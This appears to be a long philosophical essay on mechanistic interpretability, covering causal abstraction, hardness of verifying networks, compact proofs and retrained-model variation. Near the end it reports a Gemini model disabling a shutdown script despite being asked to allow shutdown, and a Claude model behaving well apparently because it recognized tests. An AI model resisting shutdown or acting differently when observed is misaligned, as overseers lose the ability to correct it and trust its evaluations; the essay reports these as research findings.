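Proportionality helps us choose between descriptions that we already know are true. Before we can say that a network has a certain internal method, we need a test of whether that description fits the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base such a test on causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its units. An algorithm with a few named steps is also a causal model. We intervene on a model by replacing a variable's rule with a fixed value and letting everything else run as usual.

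Write L for the detailed model and H for the simple one. We need a map τ that turns states of L into states of H, and a map ω that turns interventions on L into interventions on H. Then H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L_i is the detailed model after the intervention, and "Run" gives the final values of all the variables. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and carry it out on the simple model. The two results must be equal, so the models' behavior must match under interventions as well as without them.

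The simplest kind of map gives each variable of H its own group of units and ignores any units left over. Trained networks can rarely be divided this way, because one unit usually contributes to several things. Geiger and colleagues therefore let researchers first redescribe the network's activations with a new set of variables, without losing information, and then group those variables. They count a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network after some suitable redescription. Whether a network meets this definition therefore depends heavily on which redescriptions count as suitable.

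### A sum that no unit holds

A small network shows how the test works. It has three inputs and two hidden units, which pass on their sums unchanged:

- u = a + b + c
- v = a + b − c
- output = 1.5u − 0.5v

The output is always a + b + 2c. We hypothesize that the network first adds a and b to get a sum S, keeps c alongside it, and then outputs S + 2c. Neither hidden unit holds S, but we can calculate S as (u + v)/2 and c as (u − v)/2. Describing the hidden layer with S and c loses nothing, because u = S + c and v = S − c.

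To test the hypothesis, we run the network on the inputs (1, 2, 3), replace S with the value it has for (4, 5, 6), and leave c alone.

| | u | v | S | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Run on (4, 5, 6) | 15 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Run on (1, 2, 3) with S taken from (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 15 |

With S = 9 and c = 3, u must be 12 and v must be 6, so the network outputs 18 − 3 = 15. The simple model also predicts 9 + 2·3 = 15. Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention, and here it gives the right result for every pair of inputs. Copying only unit u would have failed, because it would have made u = 15 and v = 0, which changes both S and c to 7.5 and gives an output of 22.5.

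The example also suggests an answer to Ross's doubt about disjunctions. "S = 9" is true of infinitely many pairs of activations, such as 12 and 6 or 10 and 8, so setting S to 9 means intervening on a disjunction. The map specifies which pair to use, the one that leaves c unchanged.

The test can also reject a hypothesis. Suppose someone claims that the network first computes T = a + 2c and then adds b. That procedure gives the correct output for every input, so testing the network's outputs could not refute the claim. However, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same hidden activations, 6 and 0, although T is 7 for the first and 8 for the second. No map can recover T from these activations, so the claim is false of this network.

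### Maps that do the work themselves

In 2025 it turned out that the test rejects hardly anything if researchers may use any map they like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, in the sense that interchange interventions test, if five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as texts can.
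- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a unit for each of its variables in the right order and at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The small network above does not meet the second condition, because (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give the same activations. Large language models may well meet it. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the usual type of network for language models, almost surely meet it before training if we ignore rounding.

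The idea behind the theorem is that if a layer's activations still determine the input, a sufficiently complicated map can work out the input, calculate the value that the algorithm's variable would have, and put that value in its own slot. After a swap, the map can produce new activations that make the rest of the network give whatever output the algorithm specifies. The map carries out the algorithm, much as the table of correspondences supplied the chess game in the molecules of a brick. If any map is allowed, saying that such a network implements a particular algorithm therefore adds nothing to saying that it solves the task.

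Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as a stronger version of an argument that Putnam made in 1988 and John Searle in 1992, that by a loose enough standard almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Requiring a match under interventions was supposed to block that argument, but the theorem shows that it is not enough.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps to see whether the problem arises in practice. One set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm records in its single inner variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. The score is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

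The most flexible maps scored almost perfectly on models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the 31- and 70-million-weight models, which never learned the task, though less well after training than before. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, but a flexible map scored nearly perfectly at every stage. Linear maps, which can only add up multiples of the activations as we did for S, came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the results for untrained models.

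In the other main experiment, small networks received four items and had to classify whether the two pairs were alike, meaning both matched or both mismatched. With linear maps, the separate results for each pair seemed easy to locate in the early layers and much harder to locate in the third. With flexible maps, this difference disappeared. A researcher who had used only linear maps would have reported where the network makes its comparisons, and this finding would have depended on the choice of map.

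### Must a true description generalize?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their permissive definition anyway. Any map that passes the test lets someone control the network in terms of the simple model, at least in principle, and they think this is worth calling implementation. But they also think some true claims about implementation don't explain much.

They illustrate this with the same task of comparing pairs. One natural method has three steps: check whether the first pair match, check whether the second pair match, and compare the two results. A different circuit might check the first pair but get the final answer from all four items at once, without ever checking the second pair separately. If we know that the first pair match and that the final answer is "alike", we can infer that the second pair match too. A map can therefore derive a judgment about the second pair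 from a circuit that never makes one. The circuit implements the three-step method under the permissive definition. But if a child solved the task this way, we might not want to explain her success by saying that she had compared the second pair.

Geiger and colleagues argue that generalization is missing. We nearly always want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do in cases we haven't seen, or after it has learned something more. If a child really uses the three-step method on shapes and faces, she should also be able to use it on arrows once she can tell up from down. Geiger and colleagues cite Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables in language models using only linear maps. This helped them predict how the models would behave on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price is between two numbers when the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

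The experiments with flexible maps give this reply some support. The maps scored poorly when Sutter and colleagues tested them on sentences with names absent from the training data. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to read the giver's position from the activations.

The reply from Geiger and colleagues also overstates the difficulty when it says that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the interventions that the theorem promises. Sutter and colleagues report such a failure for only one of the three algorithms they tried on the pairs task, which they attribute to the limited size of their maps. The maps for the other two algorithms scored almost perfectly. So we can't count on artificial maps being too hard to learn.

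It is also unclear how far a description has to generalize. The flexible maps worked on new sentences as long as the names were familiar. And a network might use a real method that it has learned to apply only to certain names. A map trained on those names would then fail on others because the network does, and this wouldn't make the description false for the familiar cases. Someone has to say which new cases a description should cover, just as Elman had to say which sentences counted when he tested his network's grammar. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the best guide is whether an algorithm's variables are "native" to how the system works, and they expect that we will need to know how the system learns before we can tell. That seems right, but it is a research plan and doesn't yet provide a test.

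Suppose a network uses the three-step method but wrongly treats one particular pair of items as a match. On their account, the network strictly speaking implements a rival model with this mistake written into its rules, because the rival fits the network perfectly and the plain three-step model doesn't. But if we use the rival, we can't say that the network made a mistake, since its behavior matches the rival's rules exactly. Geiger and colleagues conclude that we seem to be able to talk about misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate description. Similarly, the most accurate model of a chatbot that follows 95% of its instructions would have all the failures built into its rules, so under that model none of them would count as failures.

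### Linear maps and an idle unit

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this to anyone who has reason to think that the network stores the relevant information linearly. But some small networks store information nonlinearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. They found that the networks encoded each symbol's position in the size of the activations rather than in their direction. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, but this may be partly because most researchers look only for variables stored linearly.

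*Parasite Features* (2026) argues that even linear maps are not safe. Its problem case is a unit that plays no causal role in the network but that a map can still exploit. The small network from earlier can show how this happens. We add a third hidden unit, w, which copies the input a but has an outgoing weight of 0, so it can't affect the output. The test rejected the hypothesis that the network first computes T = a + 2c and then adds b, because the hidden layer did not distinguish a from b. Now it does, and linear formulas give us both quantities:

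- T = w + u − v
- b = (u + v)/2 − w

For the inputs (1, 2, 3), T is 7 and b is 2. For (4, 5, 6), T is 16. If we put T = 16 into the run on (1, 2, 3) and leave b and w unchanged, u becomes 10.5 and v becomes −4.5. The output is 15.75 + 2.25 = 18, which matches the hypothesis's prediction of 16 + 2 = 18. The hypothesis passes this test for every pair of inputs, even though the part of the network that produces the output is the same as before.

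This example uses a map that is linear but not a rotation. *Parasite Features* reports that rotations, a narrower class that many researchers use, can also fit spurious features. In the example, we could solve the problem by deleting w before the test. In a trained network, few units have an outgoing weight of exactly 0, so deciding what to delete is harder.

### Many explanations of one network

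Even without idle units, more than one description can pass. The original network, with only u and v, also fits the hypothesis that it adds all three inputs and then adds c once more. If we take the total from (4, 5, 6), which is 15, and keep c = 3, then u is 15, v is 9 and the output is 18, which matches the predicted 15 + 3. This works if we allow linear maps in general but fails if we allow only rotations, because a rotation that picks out u as one variable has to leave v unchanged, and the output is then 22.5. Allowing only rotations would therefore favor the hypothesis about S, but nothing in the network requires that restriction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can also be several maps that match the same algorithm to the same network.

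Méloux and colleagues counted how many explanations a trained network can have. In the XOR network discussed earlier, they found 159 places where one of its two matching algorithms fitted perfectly. They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for parts of the network that still computed XOR when everything else was deleted, then for ways to read the units in each part as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 in total.

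These numbers make the problem look worse than it is, because many readings probably differ only in the cutoff they use. For example, the counting unit in network 1 can be read as a detector of "at least one on" or of "both on", depending on the cutoff, and a person who knows that it counts can see why both readings fit. But some explanations place the algorithm in different units or use different intermediate steps, and rewording them would not reconcile them.

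Bigger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because this left less spare capacity. Large language models are enormous but also perform a huge number of tasks, so it is hard to guess from these results which effect would be larger in them. Preferring the explanation that uses the fewest units did not narrow the choice to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also ask why we should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more unit.

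### Is there one true decomposition?

Many researchers hope that better methods will eventually identify a single answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) quote one survey that describes the goal of much of this work as finding "the true, disentangled features" of a network, and another that refers to "carving neural networks at their joints". They think such language assumes without argument that a network has one natural set of parts, regardless of what we want to explain.

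The assumption affects how people interpret results. A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list that it learns. Depending on the experimenter's settings, it finds fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones. Researchers often treat this as a defect because they think only one list can be the true one. Williams and colleagues compare these different lists to levels of description in biology, where one scientist studies a neuron's firing and another studies the ion channels that make it fire. Both scientists describe real mechanisms, one inside the other, and neither level is more real. Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that we often need several models for different purposes. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network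 does.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a true description of the weights leaves no room for a true description in terms of instructions. It helps less with the results of Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately compared explanations at the same level and with the same purpose. A description of a neuron doesn't compete with a description of its ion channels, but two accounts that place the same step in different units do seem to compete. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict the same results. The two hypotheses about the network with u and v may be related in the same way. They predict the same output for every input and every setting of the hidden units, and differ only in the quantities they use to describe that setting.

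Pluralists don't have to accept every description that someone finds useful. "It counts how many inputs are on" is true of network 1 but false of network 2, even if someone finds it a helpful way to think about both. Network 2's hidden units take the same values when both inputs are off as when both are on, so no map can recover a count from those values. When two accounts of a network both pass the usual tests, researchers can look for an intervention or a new kind of input for which the accounts' predictions differ, as networks 1 and 2 differ at (0.5, 0.5). If they find one, running the experiment will show that at least one of the accounts is wrong.

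## What it costs to derive a generalization from the weights

Evaluating networks 1 and 2 at (0.5, 0.5) takes two short sums but tests only one input, and a generalization also covers inputs nobody has tried. One reading of "invisible" is that no feasible procedure can extract a generalization from the weights. To test this, we can fix a network and a precisely stated generalization, then ask how much computation it takes to determine whether the generalization holds.

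### Running the network or reasoning about it

The obvious procedure is to run the network on every input. Language models commonly have vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens, so there are 100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens, the length of a short sentence. A computer that ran the model on a billion billion prompts per second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years to finish.

Testing a random sample of prompts takes far less computation than testing every possible prompt, and it works well for averages. With 10,000 random prompts, we can estimate how often a model replies in the requested language to within about one percentage point, however many possible prompts there are. But a sample can't establish that something never happens. If none of the 10,000 prompts leads to a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300 (at 95% confidence), or about 300,000 failures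 in a billion prompts.

We can also try to prove the generalization from the weights, and a short proof can cover infinitely many inputs. For example, Network 2 computes ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1). Its output is never negative, because a ReLU is never negative and both outgoing weights are 1.

### A dinner party in a ReLU network

Proofs are not always so short. Suppose we are planning a dinner. Let a = 1 if Ann comes and a = 0 if she stays away, and define b for Ben and c for Cara in the same way. One rule is that if Ben comes, Ann or Cara must come too. The unit ReLU(b − a − c) is 1 when a guest list breaks this rule and 0 otherwise. We can make a similar unit for every other rule about three guests. The output is the sum of all the units, which is the number of broken rules.

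Whether this network ever outputs 0 depends on whether any guest list satisfies every rule, and with 100 guests there are about 10³⁰ possible lists. Computer scientists call this problem 3-satisfiability, and it is NP-complete. This means a proposed solution is quick to check, and we can translate every other problem with quickly checkable solutions into this one. Nobody knows a method that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

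We wrote this network ourselves and know what every unit does, so the difficulty doesn't come from weights that are hard to read. Someone can understand each part of a network perfectly and still not know whether it ever outputs 0.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. For a given input, each unit is either active and passes on its sum, or inactive and gives 0. If we knew which units were active, the network would reduce to linear formulas, which standard methods can analyze quickly. But n units can be active or inactive in up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

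Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved useful facts about networks of that size. They studied 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. They proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialized tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units. The new method, Reluplex, starts with values that may violate some of the ReLU formulas and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case only when the repairs don't work, and many units never needed a split. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to convolutional networks, common in image recognition, likewise notes that splitting is often unnecessary.

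### Finding the part that does the work

Researchers often look for a circuit in a network, which is a subset of its units and connections that does a particular job. We might ask for the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network when we delete everything else. A network with 100 hidden units has about 10³⁰ subsets of those units.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, found that many circuit-discovery problems are intractable, and that some remain so even if we accept an approximate answer. A proposed circuit is easy to check if it only has to match the network on one input, since we can just run it, but even checking is hard if it has to match on all inputs, because we have to rule out any input on which the two differ. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*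 (2020) had already shown that some questions about why a network gave a particular answer are hard even when the network has few layers.

Less ambitious questions can be easy to answer. Suppose we want a circuit that gives the right output for one input and contains at least one unit it can't do without, but may also contain units it doesn't need. We can delete units one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the change meets these requirements, and finding it takes at most one run per unit. Adolfi and colleagues class this problem as tractable. We learn less from this circuit than we would from the smallest one, but we do identify a unit that matters.

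Fodor recognized that better instruments could make neurons easier to access. But Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) argue in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that computational hardness would remain an obstacle even if researchers overcame all the others, and that it bears on whether to study a mind through its implementation or its functions. A perfect instrument for reading a brain would give neuroscientists roughly what engineers already have for a language model, a complete list of numbers.

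### What the hardness results leave open

An NP-completeness result describes how computation time grows across a whole family of networks. It implies that no method is fast for every network, assuming P ≠ NP, as is widely believed. It doesn't determine the computation time for any particular network, and training may produce networks that are much easier than the worst case. The aircraft networks, for example, took less computation than checking all 2³⁰⁰ cases would.

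The aircraft networks do not show that trained networks are easy to analyze in general. Language models are many millions of times larger, and their inputs are not neat measurements of speed and distance. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is also possible to build networks with behavior that no efficient inspection of the weights can reveal. People would have to build such networks on purpose, however, so this result does not show that the networks we have are that hard to analyze.

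### Proving that a network finds the largest number

The best evidence about trained networks comes from very small ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each from a different seed, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Based on the dimensions they give, each network has 8,320 weights. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to try them all. On average, the networks got 99.92% right.

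Each network has one attention head, which gives each input number a share of its attention and passes on a mixture of their contents in those proportions. Gross and colleagues found that the head gives larger numbers more attention, and that raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.44. For the input 10, 12, 9, 5, the 12 gets about 3.44² ≈ 12 times as much attention as the 10, and about 90% of the total. The rest of the head mostly copies whatever gets the attention, so the network outputs 12.

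Gross and colleagues used this higher-level description to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some number b. Each proof consists of a program that calculates b from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network with this architecture, the program's result is never higher than the true accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

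| How the proof treats the inputs | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also groups the smaller numbers together | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| As above, but without a trick for adding up worst cases | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

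The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. Because attention produces a weighted average, a mixture of distracting numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. For example, if the network answers 40 for every input that ends in 30 and whose first three numbers are any mixture of 40s and 12s, of 40s and 7s, or of 40s and 30s, then it must also answer 40 for the input 40, 12, 7, 30. The program still has to consider every combination of a largest number, a last number and one other, of which there are at most 64³ = 262,144.

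The third proof avoids even these combinations. Attention depends almost entirely on a number's size and hardly at all on which number comes last, so the program can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for the whole group. This saves more time but loses some accuracy, since the worst number for one step of the calculation may not be the worst for another.

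The last row shows how much this kind of pessimism can weaken the guarantee. Suppose one quantity is 5 in case A and 0 in case B, and another is 0 in case A and 5 in case B. Their sum is always 5, but adding their separate minimums gives 0, as if both cases could occur at once. Gross and colleagues knew from studying the weights which quantities varied together and which barely varied, and they rearranged the sums to avoid most of this loss. The guarantee rose from 34.9% to 70.2%, while the length of the proof stayed about the same.

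### Why the shorter proofs needed a higher-level description

A proof that runs the network on every input requires no idea of how the network works. It allows for any 64 scores on each of the 16.8 million inputs, so it leaves about a billion numbers (2³⁰) unexplained. The second proof leaves about 16,000 unexplained, and the shorter proofs leave about 4,000 to 8,000. Every reduction came from some fact about the network's method, such as that the order of the input numbers hardly matters.

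Proofs that relied on the description "attention depends only on size" also usually gave tighter guarantees for the networks it fitted better, though it was nearly true of all 151. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a way to test the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, however people arrived at it. Compact proofs may also help with the flexible maps that could align almost any algorithm with almost any network. If a map performs the algorithm's computation itself, a proof that uses the map has to include that computation, so it is unlikely to be short.

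The description "it attends to the largest number" lets us skip calculations here, much as the concept of a glider let us skip millions of updates in the Game of Life. The explanation reading therefore rests on more than a preference for short accounts. But this higher-level description was still derived from the weights and the task alone, as was the description of network 1 as a counter.

The table includes only the operations needed to check a proof, not the time researchers spent working out what the network does. The shortest proofs also establish much weaker claims, and a guarantee of 70% is not enough for someone who needs 99.9%.

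Gross and colleagues also met an obstacle that could be worse in larger networks. Four tables of weights determine the attention, and each is close to a simple pattern plus small leftovers. When they replaced each table with its simple pattern, they had to assume that all the leftovers combined in the most harmful way. This worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Similarly, the sum of a hundred errors of +1 or −1 is usually around 10 in size, but we can't rule out 100 without knowing how the signs are related. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors mostly cancel out.

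### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, has also looked for ways to estimate a network's behavior from its weights without proving the estimate or assuming the worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating a network's average output without running it on any inputs.

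Network 2 is small enough that we can calculate its average output exactly from the weights. Suppose x1 and x2 are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each hidden unit's input then has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1² + (−1)² = 2. The average of ReLU over a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π). Each unit therefore averages √2/√(2π) = 1/√π, and the average output is 2/√π, or about 1.128. Estimating this average by running the network would take about 7,300 random inputs for a typical error of 0.01.

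With more layers, the activations no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore track the activations' averages and how the units vary together. For more precision, they also track numbers that measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve. They update all of these layer by layer. For networks with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, they prove that their best method needs about n/ε² operations to get a typical error of ε, whereas sampling needs about n²/ε². The proof assumes a small enough ε and activation functions simpler than ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the new methods beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

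The advantage of estimating from the weights over sampling grows as events get rarer. If something happens on one input in a billion, we need about a billion samples to expect to see it once, but an estimate from the weights doesn't depend on seeing it.

All these networks had random weights, so there was no learned generalization to find. Training creates structure, which may make activations depart from a bell curve in complicated ways. The method also requires a mathematical definition of the inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest board games, formal mathematics and simulated environments as suitable cases, but requests in Hindi are harder to define. Their result does show that running a network isn't always the most computationally efficient way to learn what it does on average.

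### Training a model to read weights

Researchers can also train a second model to predict a network's behavior from its weights. In 2020, Thomas Unterthiner and colleagues did this with 120,000 small image-recognition networks. Simple statistics of the weights, such as their average and spread, were enough to rank the networks by accuracy almost perfectly (an R² above 0.98). The predictors could also rank networks trained on datasets they had not seen and networks with other architectures.

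Running the predictor takes almost no compute once it is trained, but this isn't a derivation. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes the spread of the weights without changing the network's outputs. A predictor that relies on the spread must therefore be using patterns that training usually produces in good networks, and someone could mislead it by rescaling. Ranking networks by accuracy is also easier than estimating each one's accuracy, let alone determining what it has learned.

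Reordering hidden units causes trouble for predictors that look at individual weights. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) tries to recover from the weights how the training data changed over time, using networks trained on Fakeddit posts and Yelp reviews. To compare networks from different seeds, it first matches up their hidden units. It represents each unit by its incoming and outgoing weights, matches the units of every network to an average network, recalculates the average and repeats. This works within one architecture and one kind of task, but there is no obvious way to match the units of two networks that use different methods.

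### Top down or bottom up?

Researchers disagree about what to do, given how much work it takes to interpret the weights. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that AI researchers should work from the top down, starting with a model's overall characteristics, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following molecules. They favor representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many units and strengthen or weaken those patterns to change the model's behavior.

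One of their arguments is that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, so we probably couldn't explain them in a paragraph, and if we could, a much simpler model might have done the same job. This is a good argument against expecting a complete explanation. One sentence does explain nearly everything about the largest-number networks, and a one-line program could replace all 8,320 weights. But a generalization doesn't have to be complete. For example, "It replies in the language requested" is short and can be true of a model that nobody could replace with that rule.

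Hendrycks and Hiscott also warned that a compressed explanation leaves out edge cases, where the risks often are. That is true, but I think it counts against top-down descriptions at least as much. Gross and colleagues found from the weights that copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7. Only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers, so somebody who knew only that the network "returns the largest number" would probably not have checked those inputs.

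The strongest evidence cited for the difficulty of deriving generalizations from the weights was the record of interpretability research. A 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, took months to find units involved in one task, and these units accounted for the model's behavior less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Google DeepMind had also reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features.

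Later in 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team described a broader change of approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would now measure progress on specific tasks. The team wrote, "Grand goals like near-complete reverse-engineering still feel far out of reach". Its leader, Neel Nanda, also presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), and told Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead.

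The team illustrates low-effort methods with a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of math problems. The model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after a request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They reached and tested this higher-level explanation without examining the weights.

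Simple methods that use a model's internals can also help. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behavior, apparently because the model often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the model showed misaligned behavior roughly 8% of the time. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, sparse autoencoders did not beat this simpler method. But the paper still describes them as useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, and it does not claim that full reverse-engineering is useless or should stop.

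Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He pointed to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the network, including his team's work on models in which most weights are zero. That work partly avoids the hardness results, since it tries to produce networks that are easy to understand instead of finding a method for all networks. One reader replied that no human could fully understand a model, because the world is very detailed and models take on much of that detail. The reader then considered a weaker goal, that a person could answer any specific question about the model if given a lot of time. The dinner-party network suggests that even this goal may not be achievable.

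*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives a more general reason for optimism. It argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Those properties do let a researcher read every weight and repeat any experiment. But the dinner-party network has them too, so the argument is less persuasive about the computation needed to derive a generalization.

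Since then, *the pragmatic interpretability trap* has objected that if researchers judge work on a model's internals by whether it beats methods that ignore those internals, the work that survives won't be the work that produced understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* holds that both camps are partly right but that each misses something.

Compact proofs belong to neither camp, because Gross and colleagues knew from the start that the networks were supposed to return the largest number but needed the weights to find out how they did so. Their method works for any behavior with a formal scoring rule, such as returning the largest number. To apply it to "follows instructions", someone would first have to write a rule that scores every possible reply to every possible request.

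## What stays the same when a network is retrained

The 151 largest-number networks started from different random weights, yet one description of their method was nearly true of them all. Fodor's argument does not predict this. He considered it an empirical question whether higher-level kinds have lower-level counterparts. For networks, the most direct way to investigate it is to retrain with the same architecture and data but different seeds, and see which generalizations hold for every copy.

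This test is narrower than Fodor's claim, which covers every possible network. A property that all the copies share might be missing from a network with a different architecture. But if even the copies had nothing in common, that would strongly support the kind reading.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen ran the best-known experiment of this sort in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They took 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, and added a small classifier with random starting weights to each. They then trained the copies on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to predict whether the first sentence in a pair entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All the copies started with the same BERT weights and differed only in the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

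On new pairs of the usual sort, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then used pairs designed to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model will answer that it does if it only checks whether all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. On these swapped pairs, where guessing would give 50%, the copies scored from 0.0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%.

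A copy that scores 0% gives answers that fit the word-overlap rule every time, so it isn't guessing. "It goes by word overlap" is as much a higher-level generalization as "it tells subjects from objects", and the seed determined which was closer to the truth for a given copy. Even the best copy did only modestly better than chance, so none had learned the distinction reliably. Other failures hardly varied between copies. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", and the second wrongly made the senators the helpers, no copy got more than 4% of the pairs right.

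The description "scores about 84% on MNLI" is therefore like Kim's "jade". The copies have almost identical MNLI scores, but testing one on swapped pairs tells us little about how another will do on them.

In 2022, Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues examined the weights of the same 100 copies. They moved in a straight line from one network's weights to another's, with the average of the two at the halfway point, and measured the errors along the way. If errors stay low throughout, the two networks lie in the same "basin". *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that sorting the copies by basin gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their performance on the word-overlap pairs.

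This is close to what someone would need to refute Fodor. Researchers can tell whether two networks share a basin from their weights and their errors on the ordinary task, without using any swapped sentences, and the result predicts how the networks treat swapped sentences. The main limitation is that all the copies began as the same BERT, so their hidden units stayed in matching order. Networks trained from scratch don't have this advantage.

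### Equally good on the test

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar variation in models outside language. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data like the training data. These models may behave quite differently on other data.

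They distinguish underspecification from cases in which the data favor a bad method. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink was a good clue in the training images, so we would expect retrained copies to use it too. When a procedure is underspecified, the data don't favor a single method, and the random seed can determine which one the network learns.

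D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, from different seeds.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the altered ones. In another case, eye disease classifiers differed only in the random seed used for the last stage of training. Two of them were about equally well calibrated on images from the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type.

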